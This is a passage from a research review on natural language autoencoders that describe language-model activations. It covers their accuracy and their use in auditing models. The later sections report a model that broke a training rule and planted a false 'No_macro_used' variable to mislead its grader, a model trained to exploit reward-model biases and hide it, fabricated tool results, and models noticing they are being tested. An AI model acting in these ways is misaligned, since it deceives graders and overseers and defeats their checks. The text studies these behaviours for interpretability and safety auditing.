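| Is the news story about sports? | 94.2 | 91.5 | 98.8 | 97.8 |
| Past tense or not | 97.5 | 94.5 | 98.5 | 91.2 |
| Singular or plural | 96.2 | 88.5 | 96.7 | 63.4 |
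| Language of the text | 99.5 | 50.7 | 99.2 | 54.8 |

The probes scored higher every time. Descriptions came close on broad topics such as sports, but they were useless for identifying the language, where guessing would give 50%. Chalnev suspected that this was because the training texts were all in English. Adding other languages raised the scores to 78.5% and 85.5%, still well below the probe. The comparison favors probes because each one was trained on the question it had to answer, while the verbalizer produced its description without being given the question. Chalnev concludes that someone who already knows what to ask about an activation should train a probe.

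A small arithmetic test shows most clearly what the descriptions leave out. Chalnev gave the model expressions such as "4 * 7 =" and took the activation just before the answer. The descriptions contained the right answer for 46% of the problems with one-digit answers and for none of those with two- or three-digit answers. A probe on the same activations identified the first digit of every two-digit answer. So the model had already computed at least part of the answer, but the verbalizer left it out and mostly wrote common numbers like 5, 10 and 12.

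Chalnev attributes this to the reward, which favors text that puts the reconstructor into a state similar to the original. Guessing the words before the activation does this well, and describing the activation may not do it any better. Chalnev expects the warm start to matter a lot, because the reconstructor learns to read whatever the verbalizer writes at first, and later training reinforces that way of writing. The verbalizer would then keep guessing the input or describing the activation, whichever it started with. If that is right, the more thoughtful style of Anthropic's NLAs may come as much from Claude's summaries as from the loss.

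### NLAs for open models

Anthropic has released its training code and several trained NLAs, so other researchers can test the method without access to Claude. The verbalizer *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av* describes activations from layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and comes with its reconstructor. The pair reached an FVE of 0.752 on its training data, half from chat conversations and half from web pages. Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research, hosts NLAs for Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B that anyone can try on their own prompts.

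*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that NLAs still work on lightly fine-tuned versions of their target model, with little loss of FVE. This could save an auditor from training a new NLA for every variant of a model.

The reconstructor has proved less flexible. In *Natural Language Autoencoders*, Lin and Chanin (2026) describe informal experiments at Neuronpedia with SAE features. When they gave the verbalizer a feature's direction in place of an activation, it sometimes wrote a reasonable label. When they gave the reconstructor an existing label, its output almost always matched the feature's direction very poorly. They suspect a mistake in the approach itself. It might fail because the reconstructor was trained on sets of several paragraphs, each set describing an entire activation, while a label describes a single direction in a few words.

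## 2026: Whether the descriptions are true

An NLA's loss doesn't require its descriptions to be true. Nearly all the evidence about their truth comes from claims about the input, which anyone can check in the transcript, but auditors care most about the model's reasoning.

### Themes and details

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran their NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary texts, such as a passage about Korean historical records. Claude Haiku 4.5 then picked out the claims in each description that could be checked against the text, judged whether each was true, and rated how specific it was. The researchers found Haiku generally reliable, though it sometimes put claims in the wrong category.

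Claims about themes (for example, that the text concerns records of the Joseon dynasty) were true more often than claims about details, such as supposed quotations. False claims were usually still related to the text. For example, one false claim was that the passage referred to the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok" (the Korean title of the dynasty's annals), a source the passage never named.

Claims that the NLA repeated across tokens were also more likely to be true. The researchers ran it on the last ten tokens of each text and counted how often a claim about the final token had also appeared at earlier ones. But the repeats aren't independent evidence, since neighboring activations have much in common and the same verbalizer describes them all. The verbalizer could repeat a stock guess for the same reasons.

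They also deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. On average, deleting a true claim did more damage than deleting a false one, and deleting a false claim related to the text did more damage than deleting an unrelated one. Both trends were noisy, so the reconstructor is only a weak check on any single claim. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, although one might expect the verbalizer to shift toward true claims because they help the reconstruction more.

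Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that these results cover only claims about the input text. But the researchers use the same rules of thumb to read descriptions of a model's reasoning, trusting themes over details and repeated claims over single ones. These rules may sometimes fail for reasoning. A text's theme persists over many tokens, but an intermediate conclusion might appear at only one or two, so a reader who looked for repetition would dismiss it.

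### A false sentence that rebuilds perfectly

According to Šekrst and Geld, the deletion results are what one would expect if the reconstructor responded to closeness rather than truth. A false but related claim still points to roughly the right region of activation space, so it helps reconstruction. True claims help most because they are usually the closest. More generally, they argue that a good reconstruction shows that a description contains enough information to identify the activation, but not that it correctly describes what the activation encodes or does.

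A small invented example makes this concrete. Suppose that every input is a question about a state capital, and that a layer produces only four activations, one for each state:

| State in question | Activation | Description | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | (1, 0) | "A travel guide to Texas" | (1, 0) |
| California | (0, 1) | "A travel guide to California" | (0, 1) |
| Ohio | (−1, 0) | "A travel guide to Ohio" | (−1, 0) |
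| Maine | (0, −1) | "A travel guide to Maine" | (0, −1) |

All four descriptions are false, since none of the inputs is a travel guide. But the reconstructor can output the right vector from the state's name alone. The error is zero and the average squared distance from the mean is 1, so the FVE is $1 - 0/1 = 1$, the highest possible score. Replacing "a travel guide to" with "a question about" would make every description true without changing the score.

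The same goes for claims about the computation. "The model is using Texas to find a capital" and "the model represents Texas but will not use it" would both make this reconstructor output (1, 0). Only an intervention, such as swapping Texas for California, could show which description is true.

Real reconstructors take more than one word into account, so the wording of a false claim can affect the score. Šekrst and Geld imagine a description that links an activation to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. Replacing the added claim with a false one, that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only to the extent that the new words moved the reconstructed vector.

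In one experiment, *How robust are natural language autoencoders* gave an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B a warm start on implausible statements instead of Claude's usual guesses. According to Denamganaï's summary, this NLA ended with an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for the standard one, although only 0.7% of its claims were plausible. For the standard NLA, 7.6% of claims were plausible, down from 21% before reinforcement learning. These percentages depend on a language model's judgment of what is plausible, but if FVE measured truth, the two NLAs' FVEs should have differed by much more than 0.02.

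### What edits and other methods can confirm

However, NLA descriptions have passed tests that don't depend on the loss. Replacing "rabbit" with "mouse" or "reward" with "penalty" in a description changed what Opus 4.6 wrote. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that the descriptions agreed strongly with SAE features, though they had trouble measuring this because the features were usually broader than the descriptions' claims.

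Their best example concerns a claim about the model's processing. A user gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and asked it to use a tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492. Opus reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The NLA's descriptions suggested that Opus had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that answer. The researchers then built an attribution graph, which estimates how much each feature contributes to an output. In the graph, features for numbers ending in 91 were already active while Opus processed the problem, and they contributed more to the final answer than the tool's result did.

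In another case, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions referred to Russian well before the model wrote any, which led the researchers to suspect faulty training data. They later found training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the response was still in the original language.

Šekrst and Geld accept these findings but credit the other methods for them, not the reconstruction score. They argue that the edit to "mouse" shows that the word picks out a certain state, but that only the steered model's behavior shows what that state does. This seems right, and NLAs could still be a good source of hypotheses. It is harder to judge how good a source they are from selected case studies, because these don't show how many plausible hypotheses turned out to be wrong.

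The reply also fails where auditors most need it. Nobody can look up whether a production model has a hidden goal, and tests of whether a model believes it is being evaluated would give the same results if the activation merely encoded that the prompt looks artificial. Šekrst and Geld suggest editing a claim about what a state does and checking whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the score doesn't support the claim. If it does, one can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions. But as with the earlier edits, successful steering wouldn't show that the original claim correctly described the activation.

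They also want researchers to publish the error rate for checkable claims and treat it as a lower bound for uncheckable ones. Publishing the rate is a good idea, but there is no good reason to call it a lower bound, because claims that are harder to check, such as those about reasoning, aren't necessarily wrong more often.

### How many claims the text supports

In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured the error rate on open models. They tested four NLAs released by Anthropic and retrained three with the standard recipe, for Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B.

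The language model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash judged the descriptions separately for usefulness, support and writing quality. To test usefulness, it received only the description and answered questions about the source text's topic or grammar, chose the text's true continuation from ten candidates, or predicted whether the target model would answer, refuse or ask for clarification. To test support, it received both the description and the source text, split the description into single claims, and marked each as supported, contradicted or unsupported. To test writing quality, it received only the description and counted defects such as repetition and contradictions.

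Descriptions from the released NLAs allowed the judge to answer 79% to 86% of the classification questions and to find the right continuation at least 96% of the time, but between 76% and 93% of their claims were contradicted or unsupported. One source text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, while the description gave it as "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". Two of the wrong surnames resemble the right one, which may be how such errors help the reconstructor.

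To check that the descriptions conveyed more than the topic, Lek and colleagues paired similar texts with different answers. "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book" have the same words but different lenders. If $y$ is the correct answer for a text, $z$ its description and $z'$ the description of the paired text, the score is

$$\log \frac{p(y \mid z)}{p(y \mid z')}$$

A description that mentioned only a loan would score zero. During training, the average score rose from 0.6–1.1 to 1.2–2.4, depending on the model. A score of 1.2 means the right description makes the correct answer about three times as probable as the wrong description does, and 2.4 means about eleven times.

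Unsupported claims and writing defects increased too. An index that averages the two, each relative to its value after the warm start, correlated with FVE at 0.78 for Qwen, 0.90 for Apertus and 0.96 for Gemma. Anything that grows steadily during training will correlate with FVE, so these correlations don't show that better reconstruction causes the errors. The increase also conflicts less than it might seem with the flat rate that Anthropic's researchers reported, because they also found that the writing got worse, and the share of unsupported claims in the new study rose by no more than about 11 percentage points.

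A claim that the text doesn't support may still be true of the activation, for example if the model misread its input. But such cases can't account for most of the errors, since no plausible misreading or inference would turn Grizzell into Kristopher Ellis.

### Changing one claim

Another way to test a claim is to change it and see whether the reconstruction suffers. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, did this for 1,517 specific claims by a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. The score $\tilde r$ is the cosine similarity between the reconstruction and the activation, rescaled so that 0 is the level for mismatched pairs and 1 is perfect. If $z_{\neg c}$ is the description with only claim $c$ changed to a false alternative, the claim counts as grounded when

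$$\tilde r(z) - \tilde r(z_{\neg c}) > \tau$$

for some small threshold $\tau$. The full descriptions scored 0.84, but only 2.1% of the claims were grounded at a threshold of 0.05, and 4.2% at 0.02. Paraphrasing a description preserved its score, while masking its content words ruined it. Dingeto concludes that the score depends on the general meaning of the text rather than on particular facts.

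The 2% is a lower bound, because even when the activation definitely encoded a topic, the test detected it only 28% of the time. The test may miss a true detail that makes up only a small part of the activation, because changing the word then has little effect. Probes suggest, however, that many details really were missing from the activation and that the verbalizer filled them in. After correction for chance, the probes recovered specific facts with about 6% accuracy, compared with 18% for the general meaning.

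Denamganaï tested whether the reconstructor could at least distinguish a true claim from a false alternative. The experiment paired each claim with a different specific claim, although its negation would have been ideal, since exactly one of the two must be true. For example, it replaced "trademark" with "copyright" in one description and left the rest unchanged. The reconstructor turned both versions into vectors, and the version whose vector was closer to the true activation counted as its choice. This test should favor the NLA, because a human reader can't compare a description with the activation.

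The original descriptions won all 320 comparisons with descriptions of other conversations. They won only 60.2% of comparisons with altered versions in which one claim was changed, where guessing would give 50%. This result comes from 35 conversations, and its 95% interval runs from 47.1% to 72.8%, so it might be no better than chance. The altered versions identified the right conversation among 40 almost as often as the originals did (94.9% against 95.0%).

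The reconstructor was more sensitive to wording than to truth. A one-claim rival increased the angle between the reconstruction and the activation by an average of 0.06 degrees, while a light paraphrase that kept every claim increased it by 1.78 degrees. The reconstructor did show a faint sign of sensitivity to truth, since the rivals gave a result of 60.2%, while swapping a word without regard to meaning gave results between 48% and 51%.

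A serious weakness of the experiment is that it assumes the NLA's original description is true. Lek and colleagues found that 92.6% of the claims by a released NLA for the same model lacked support. If "trademark" was also false, the reconstructor had no right answer to find, so the low score could reflect bad descriptions as much as a bad reconstructor. Either way, a high reconstruction score does little to show whether "trademark" is true.

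### Swapping the reconstructor

A false word can also be useful if the verbalizer and reconstructor share a private meaning for it. Paraphrasing can't reveal this, as in the earlier example of an NLA that swaps "rabbit" and "senate". Dingeto found that it can be revealed by giving the descriptions to a reconstructor that has never trained with the verbalizer.

The experiment used artificial stories and marketplace scenes that a program creates by filling the slots of a template, so the true content of every activation is known exactly. In all five standard training runs, the NLA developed false words that the reconstruction depended on, which Dingeto calls private codes. It might use "mirror" whenever the object in a story was a lamp. For the affected slots, the share of claims that were grounded exceeded the share that were true by 0.30 to 0.80.

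With the independent reconstructor, the grounded share for these slots fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23. True claims stayed grounded, so the independent reconstructor wasn't just worse overall. In one marketplace code, the NLA used a slot whose value came after the activation in the text, so the activation couldn't have contained it. The verbalizer must have been using the word to convey something else.

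It isn't clear how much this matters for NLAs of real language models, which start from fluent summaries and have a much larger vocabulary. Denamganaï cites a finding by Audrey Anurin that a reconstructor for one released model can use descriptions from another model's verbalizer. Doing so loses the equivalent of 20% to 60% of the gain from reinforcement learning. Most of the content must therefore be in ordinary English. Private meanings may explain part of the loss, but differences between the models may too.

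### Rewarding a description for what it rules out

Lek and colleagues tried to reduce false claims by changing the reward. The standard reward can ignore useful information even if the reconstructor is perfect. Suppose that a description $z$ fits several activations $H$, all of length one, and let $\mu(z)$ be their average. For a guess $u$ of length one, the expected squared error is $2 - 2\,u \cdot \mu(z)$, so the best guess points in the direction of $\mu(z)$ and gives

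$$\min_{u}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert H - u\rVert^2 \mid z\big] = 2 - 2\,\lVert \mu(z)\rVert$$

In the example with four states, the description "Texas or California" leaves two possible activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), and the error is about 0.59. "Texas or Ohio" also narrows four possibilities to two, but its activations, (1, 0) and (−1, 0), average to zero. The error is then 2, the same as with no description, so the verbalizer gets no reward for this information.

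Their method, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description:

$$x = a\,h + b\,\epsilon \qquad a^2 + b^2 = 1$$

where $\epsilon$ is random noise. The reconstructor has to work out what the noise was. If the noisy vector lies halfway between Texas and California, "Texas or Ohio" now helps, because it rules out California. The verbalizer's reward is the negative error over a range of noise levels,

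$$R(h,z) = -\frac{1}{2}\int_{-8}^{8} \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\,\lVert \epsilon - \hat\epsilon(x,\lambda,z)\rVert^2 \, d\lambda \qquad \lambda = \log\frac{a^2}{b^2}$$

where $\hat\epsilon$ is the reconstructor's estimate of the noise. With an ideal reconstructor, "Texas or Ohio" would earn about $\ln 2$ more than an uninformative description, which is exactly the value of halving the possibilities.

These are the results for the three models that Lek and colleagues trained, along with the released NLAs for two of them:

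| Model | Training | Classification accuracy (%) | Claims without support (%) | Writing defects per description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Released | 79.4 | 92.6 | 2.45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Standard, retrained | 79.7 | 83.7 | 1.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Flow-NLA | 80.3 | 71.9 | 0.99 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Released | 84.7 | 83.1 | 1.78 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Standard, retrained | 84.2 | 77.8 | 1.38 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Flow-NLA | 83.8 | 60.8 | 0.89 |
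| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Standard, retrained | 77.5 | 81.3 | 1.50 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Flow-NLA | 78.4 | 72.8 | 0.75 |

Flow-NLA made fewer unsupported claims than the standard method on every model and was about as useful, except that it scored somewhat lower at predicting the behavior of Qwen and Apertus. But most of its claims were still unsupported. Its error rate stayed close to or below the rate after the warm start, so it mainly kept further training from increasing the error rate.

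It is also unclear why the method works. The new reward depends on which activations a description allows, and it never compares the text with the source, just as the old one didn't. Lek and colleagues concede that it could still reward unsupported wording, and that other differences between the training runs may have contributed. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* also reports that extensions to the method reduce false claims and that longer training can hurt performance on some auditing tests.

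### Training the target model instead

Dingeto first tried rewarding the verbalizer directly for grounded claims. The reward went up, but an independent audit found no improvement, because the verbalizer had only changed the form of its sentences. Training the target model to move its activations closer to their reconstructions was worse, because it erased information that probes had been able to read. Anything the reconstruction left out counted as an error to remove.

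Dingeto's own method, RECAP, trains the target model to store chosen facts in a form that a linear probe can read. It adds small linear classifiers to the model and minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{LM}}(\theta) + w\,\mathcal{L}_{\phi}\big(h(\theta), y\big)$$

where the first term is the usual loss for predicting text, $\theta$ are the model's weights, and the second term measures how badly the classifiers predict the facts $y$ from the activation $h$. The number $w$ sets how much this matters. Because the model might adapt to these particular classifiers, Dingeto evaluated the results only with new probes.

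In the artificial scenes, the new probes read the chosen facts perfectly in all five runs, and the text-prediction loss rose by only 0.001. Descriptions from new NLAs trained on these models gave the facts correctly almost every time, and no private codes appeared.

The results were weaker on Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model. The chosen facts were whether certain words had occurred in the recent text. For up to 64 words, new probes scored between 0.95 and 1.00, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 without RECAP, where guessing scores 0.5. But only 44% to 46% of the words that the verbalizer named had occurred, which is far from reliable, though much better than the 6% without RECAP. Many false words still influenced the reconstruction, so it isn't clear that the private codes had disappeared.

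The probes were therefore more useful than the descriptions. When a probe checked the verbalizer's claims, it ranked true ones above false ones with a score of 0.965, compared with 0.823 without RECAP. Dingeto recommends using the verbalizer to generate claims and a probe to check them, but this works only for facts that someone chose before training. Words outside the chosen list became no easier to read, and covering 512 words raised the text-prediction loss by 0.14 to 0.20. The benefit also faded within a few hundred steps of further training without the classifiers.

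RECAP also can't show that the model uses the facts it stores. When Dingeto replaced activations that contained the chosen facts, the model's behavior barely changed.

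## 2026: What descriptions add beyond probes, features and the transcript

A description with many false claims can still help an investigator who checks them. Whether it is worth generating depends on what the investigator could have learned from a probe, from SAE features, or by having a capable language model read the transcript. Chalnev found that probes did better on questions chosen in advance, so the main argument for NLAs is that they may help when investigators don't yet know what to ask.

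### Finding the cause of a strange reply

Anthropic used NLAs to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. The most practical result concerns the early version that sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. In other transcripts it switched to Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues searched the descriptions for the names of languages. The language of the coming reply appeared long before the reply began, while other foreign languages hardly appeared, so the verbalizer wasn't just mentioning foreign languages indiscriminately. In the Russian case the user mentioned vodka, but the descriptions referred to Russian before that word, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

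These early references led the researchers to the faulty, half-translated training data. They argue that it's hard to imagine a question to an activation oracle that would have produced the same clue. An oracle asked whether the model represented the user as Russian might also have answered yes because the question suggested it, while a verbalizer gets no such hint.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether the NLA was needed to find the cause of the behavior. They described the behavior, without its cause, to Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, whose training data predate the NLA paper, and asked each model ten times for the five most likely causes. The faulty training data was among the first three guesses in all ten of Opus 4.1's answers and in six of Opus 4.5's.

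They did the same for three other case studies: the rigged calculator, the planned rhyme, and a problem called answer thrashing, in which Opus 4.6 kept giving a wrong answer even though its written calculations reached the right one. The published cause was among the first three guesses at least eight times out of ten. For answer thrashing, the published cause was that the model had memorized math problems with incorrect answers, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had suspected before they used the NLA.

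The people who wrote these summaries already knew the causes, which may have made guessing easier. Still, the result seriously weakens the claim that NLAs give auditors ideas they wouldn't otherwise have. The Russian descriptions did provide a reason to pursue one guess before the others. That is useful when checking a guess means searching a huge training set, but it is a smaller benefit than supplying new ideas, and it depends on the descriptions favoring the right guess.

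### Measuring whether a model suspects a test

Auditors also want to know about suspicions that a model doesn't state. In one of Anthropic's safety tests, Claude learns that an engineer named Kyle is going to replace it and is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail him and its reasoning never mentioned a test, but the descriptions included "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". If the model behaved well because it recognized a test, its good behavior is weak evidence of how it would behave in real use.

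To measure this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript, generated a description at each one, and had a language model judge whether the description referred to a test. They counted a transcript as showing awareness if at least one description did. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the judge 97% of the time.

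Because one description is enough, rare mistakes add up. If the judge wrongly flags each description with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of flagging the transcript is

$$1 - (1-p)^{50}$$

which is about 5% for $p = 0.001$ and 40% for $p = 0.01$. The controls are therefore essential. Among 50 transcripts of real coding work at Anthropic, the method flagged two, both of them conversations about designing evaluations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treated this 4% as the noise level. The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned being tested. Anthropic reports 16% for a test of destructive actions during coding and 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, but less than 1% for real conversations on Claude.ai. Two out of 50 is a small count on which to base a noise level, so rates just above 5% mean little,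 but 26% is clearly different from real use.

The comparison with real traffic was one of three manipulations. In another, the researchers steered the model with the difference between its activations on a prompt that announced a test and on a matched prompt that didn't. Steering toward the test prompt raised measured awareness on all six evaluations they tried, and steering away lowered it. In the third, they had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to sound more natural. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted to identify it. Measured awareness was lower or unchanged on all eleven, although several of the differences were within noise.

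Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state distinguishes tests from real use, but argue that it may register only an artificial prompt or a benchmark's format, rather than a belief. Some of the evidence supports them. The judge counted "Consistent with swebench task format" as awareness, for example, but a model can recognize a benchmark's format without believing that it is being tested. The steering result is harder to explain by formatting, because the vector came from a prompt that explicitly announced a test. But it shows only that the verbalizer reports the idea of a test when someone adds that idea to the activations. The manipulation experiments also measured only the descriptions, so they can't show whether any suspicion affected the model's behavior.

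Fraser-Taliente and colleagues caution that a rate of 20% doesn't mean the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time, and they recommend using the measure only to compare evaluations or conditions. It can also miss obvious cases. On the blackmail test, the model wrote that it suspected a test more often than the NLA detected suspicion. This is partly because 50 random tokens can easily miss one passage in a response of several thousand. But even descriptions of tokens right next to the written suspicion failed to mention it, which is more worrying because the transcript shows what they should have contained.

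Asking the model afterward whether the conversation was a test would take much less compute. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues object that the model might work out the answer only when asked, or might lie. They also concede that linear probes may detect this kind of awareness just as well. They didn't compare the methods, so their results don't show that an NLA is the best tool for such a specific question.

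During training, Claude Mythos Preview was told to avoid macros (a kind of code shortcut), but it used one anyway and added a variable named "No_macro_used" with the value "True". Its output didn't mention grading, but descriptions of its internal representations referred to a grader and treated the variable as a way to mislead it. Anyone who read the code would have noticed the false statement, and Karvonen and colleagues point out that auditors usually suspect this kind of motive from the start, so the descriptions support that suspicion but aren't its source.

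### Auditing a model with a planted objective

In the cases above, nobody knows for certain what the model represented. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore also tested NLAs on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to have a hidden objective. The training data included invented documents about a University of Oxford paper that supposedly listed 52 biases of reward models, which score responses during training. One bias was a preference for recipes that include chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of the biases and to hide that it was doing so.

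The auditor was Claude Sonnet 4.6. Depending on the condition, it could talk to the target, read NLA descriptions, look up SAE features or search the training data. To succeed, it had to find the root cause, not just notice the chocolate. The root cause was that the target had learned of these biases as documented flaws of reward models. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports. The researchers had adjusted its instructions until its verdicts matched their own on 22 reports. One adjustment gave credit for evidence from the model's internals, which earlier instructions had undervalued. This seems fair, but it favors the tools under test.

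According to Anthropic, auditors without access to the training data won 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical successful run, the auditor got the target to add chocolate to a recipe, read the descriptions across the response, and found a phrase like "known reward model biases". Such phrases were most common at the token that opens the assistant's turn.

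The SAE had features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connects them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had trained both the SAE and the NLA on generic text that didn't include the Oxford documents. An SAE learns its dictionary only from the activations in its training data, so it may have no entry for a concept that is rare there. But the verbalizer began as a copy of the target, so it already had whatever the target had learned from the documents.

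This makes the result harder to interpret, because the verbalizer might detect chocolate in the activation and add the Oxford paper from its own weights. An auditor might not mind, since those weights came from the target. But a mention of the paper wouldn't then show that the target represented it while writing the recipe. A verbalizer trained from an ordinary copy of Haiku 3.5 would have been a useful control.

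An NLA still raised auditors' win rate when they could search all of the target's training data, but it didn't help when they could search only the pretraining corpus, which contained the Oxford documents. Auditors with only the pretraining corpus often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe the NLA as nearly a distraction in that condition. These auditors also did better than those with all the data, who tended to assume that the fault lay in later training and searched there. NLAs also didn't significantly increase the number of separate biases that auditors found.

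The layer also mattered. The successful NLA was trained on a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier research had located a feature for reward-model bias. Descriptions from NLAs trained two thirds of the way through, the depth used for the other Claude NLAs, mentioned specific biases but never reward models. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose, and training an NLA for every layer would be very expensive.

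A 12% to 15% win rate is low, but auditors can repeat the audit. If runs were independent, ten of them would include at least one success with a probability of

$$1 - 0.88^{10} \approx 0.72 \quad\text{to}\quad 1 - 0.85^{10} \approx 0.80$$

compared with less than 0.27 without an NLA. The auditor would still have to recognize the correct report among the wrong ones, which is easier if the correct one suggests something that can be checked. This is the best evidence so far that NLAs can reveal something other tools miss, though it comes from a single model with an objective planted by training.

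### Starting an oracle from an NLA

If an NLA learns a general skill of reading activations, it should be a good starting point for an activation oracle. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took the Opus 4.6 verbalizer at four stages of its training and trained each version on Pan and colleagues' questions and answers. For comparison, they first trained other copies of Opus to reproduce the 1 to 50 tokens before an activation, a method called PastLens that takes less compute. They then trained these copies on the same questions.

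All the oracles that started from an NLA did better than one with no preparation. But more NLA training didn't reliably help, and the version that had only had the warm start on Claude's summaries sometimes beat the later ones. PastLens was often about as good, and it is simpler and needs less compute. On one test, though, models prepared with two or three million PastLens sequences ignored the question and tried to reproduce the preceding text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that an NLA isn't currently the most practical way to get a good oracle.

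The oracles were unreliable whatever their starting point. Simple rewording of a question shifted scores by about 10% in either direction. When asked about a model's response to a request for help bypassing electronic locks, one oracle gave a made-up explanation about making a brand name memorable.

*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that oracles performed at or only slightly above chance on three tasks where recovering nearby text couldn't help. Just before the model answered A or B, the oracle predicted its choice with a score of 0.55, where guessing gives 0.5. A probe on the same kind of activations scored 0.77 at detecting when the model was telling users what they wanted to hear, but that score comes from the probe's training data and would probably be lower on new data.

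The oracle did predict neighboring tokens in a model's written reasoning better than an ordinary language model. The oracle received the activations for a stretch of text, while the language model received the text itself. On a scale from 0 to 1, *Current activation oracles are hard to use* reports scores of 0.38 for the oracle and 0.30 for the language model on the next token, and 0.45 and 0.20 on the previous one. The activations also contain context from earlier text, which may explain the oracle's advantage.

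### Knowledge the model can't state

A fair test of NLAs needs questions whose answers are known but hard to get from the text. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing built such questions for Qwen3-8B around three facts: the age group of a blog's author, the period in which a book was written, and the native language of someone writing in English. These facts should help a model predict text, but a chat assistant rarely has reason to state them. The researchers removed texts that gave the answer away.

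They then asked Qwen3-8B for each fact in 32 different wordings. In one condition it read the full text, and in the other it read only NLA descriptions of four to eight of its own activations on that text. With almost every wording, it was more accurate with the descriptions, even though they summarize the activations imperfectly.

But Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen when given only the text. The information was in the transcript, but Qwen couldn't state it reliably. An auditor with access to Opus would have less need for the NLA. The result matters more for the most capable models, because their auditors may not have a stronger model to read the transcript. However, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the warm-start summaries, which may have taught the verbalizer to mention the sort of facts a stronger reader would infer.

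In another test, Bazzani and Mossing examined whether a description can reveal why a model made a mistake. Qwen saw 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square beside the correct option, then one with the square beside a wrong option. They called the wrong answer "influenced" if Qwen answered correctly without the misleading square, and "not influenced" if it made the same mistake anyway. A judge then read a description of the activation at the last square and estimated which label applied. This is harder than noticing that the square marks a wrong option, because the label depends on what Qwen would have answered without it.

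The third test concerns fabrication. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen clerical tasks, such as finding a citation, that were impossible because a tool was broken. They kept the cases in which Qwen reliably made up a result without admitting it. Some descriptions of the invented passage contained phrases like "mock license records", which the judge counted as signs that the model represented the result as false. The judge found such signs in only about 1% of descriptions of honest passages. Results varied so much between training runs that the researchers didn't use this test to rank NLAs.

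### More layers, more positions, fewer false claims

Results in the planted-objective audit depended on the layer, which suggests giving the verbalizer several layers at once. Bazzani and Mossing gave it the activations from layers 8 to 35 at one token, while the reconstructor still rebuilt only layer 24. This verbalizer was better than the standard NLA at finding secret words that were easiest to read in early layers, and it did about as well or better on the other tests.

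Their next version adds a summary of earlier positions. It compares the current activation $h_t$ with each earlier one $h_s$ and takes a weighted sum:

$$z_t = \sum_{s<t} a_s\, W_V h_s \qquad a = \mathrm{softmax}_s\!\left(\tau\, \frac{h_t}{\lVert h_t\rVert}\cdot\frac{W_K h_s}{\lVert W_K h_s\rVert}\right)$$

where $W_V$, $W_K$ and $\tau$ are learned. This is the same kind of attention that a transformer uses. It improved the test on historical periods and made little difference elsewhere.

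Giving the verbalizer 12 neighboring activations directly worked less well, because its descriptions copied more of the source text. The longest copied passage grew from an average of 2.8 tokens to 11.2. Bazzani and Mossing then trained a reconstructor on the last 12 tokens of the text, with no description, and it reached an FVE of 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for this NLA. A verbalizer could therefore achieve most of the NLA's score by quoting those tokens.

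They also tried to reduce false claims directly. For the last 50 rounds of training, a judge compared each description with the source text and with several ways the model might continue it, and gave it a score $s$ from 1 to 9. The verbalizer's reward became

$$r + 0.0213 \cdot \frac{s-5}{4}$$

where $r$ is the usual reward for reconstruction. Claims about the text became substantially more accurate, without a clear loss on other tests except a lower sensitivity to concepts that the researchers had injected. When they had used such a reward throughout training, the verbalizer had learned to avoid errors by being vague. One of its descriptions called an event's purpose a "broader significance or institutional recognition element". The judge can check only claims about the text and its continuations, so claims about the model's own reasoning earned and cost nothing. The reward doesn't directly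 make those more truthful.

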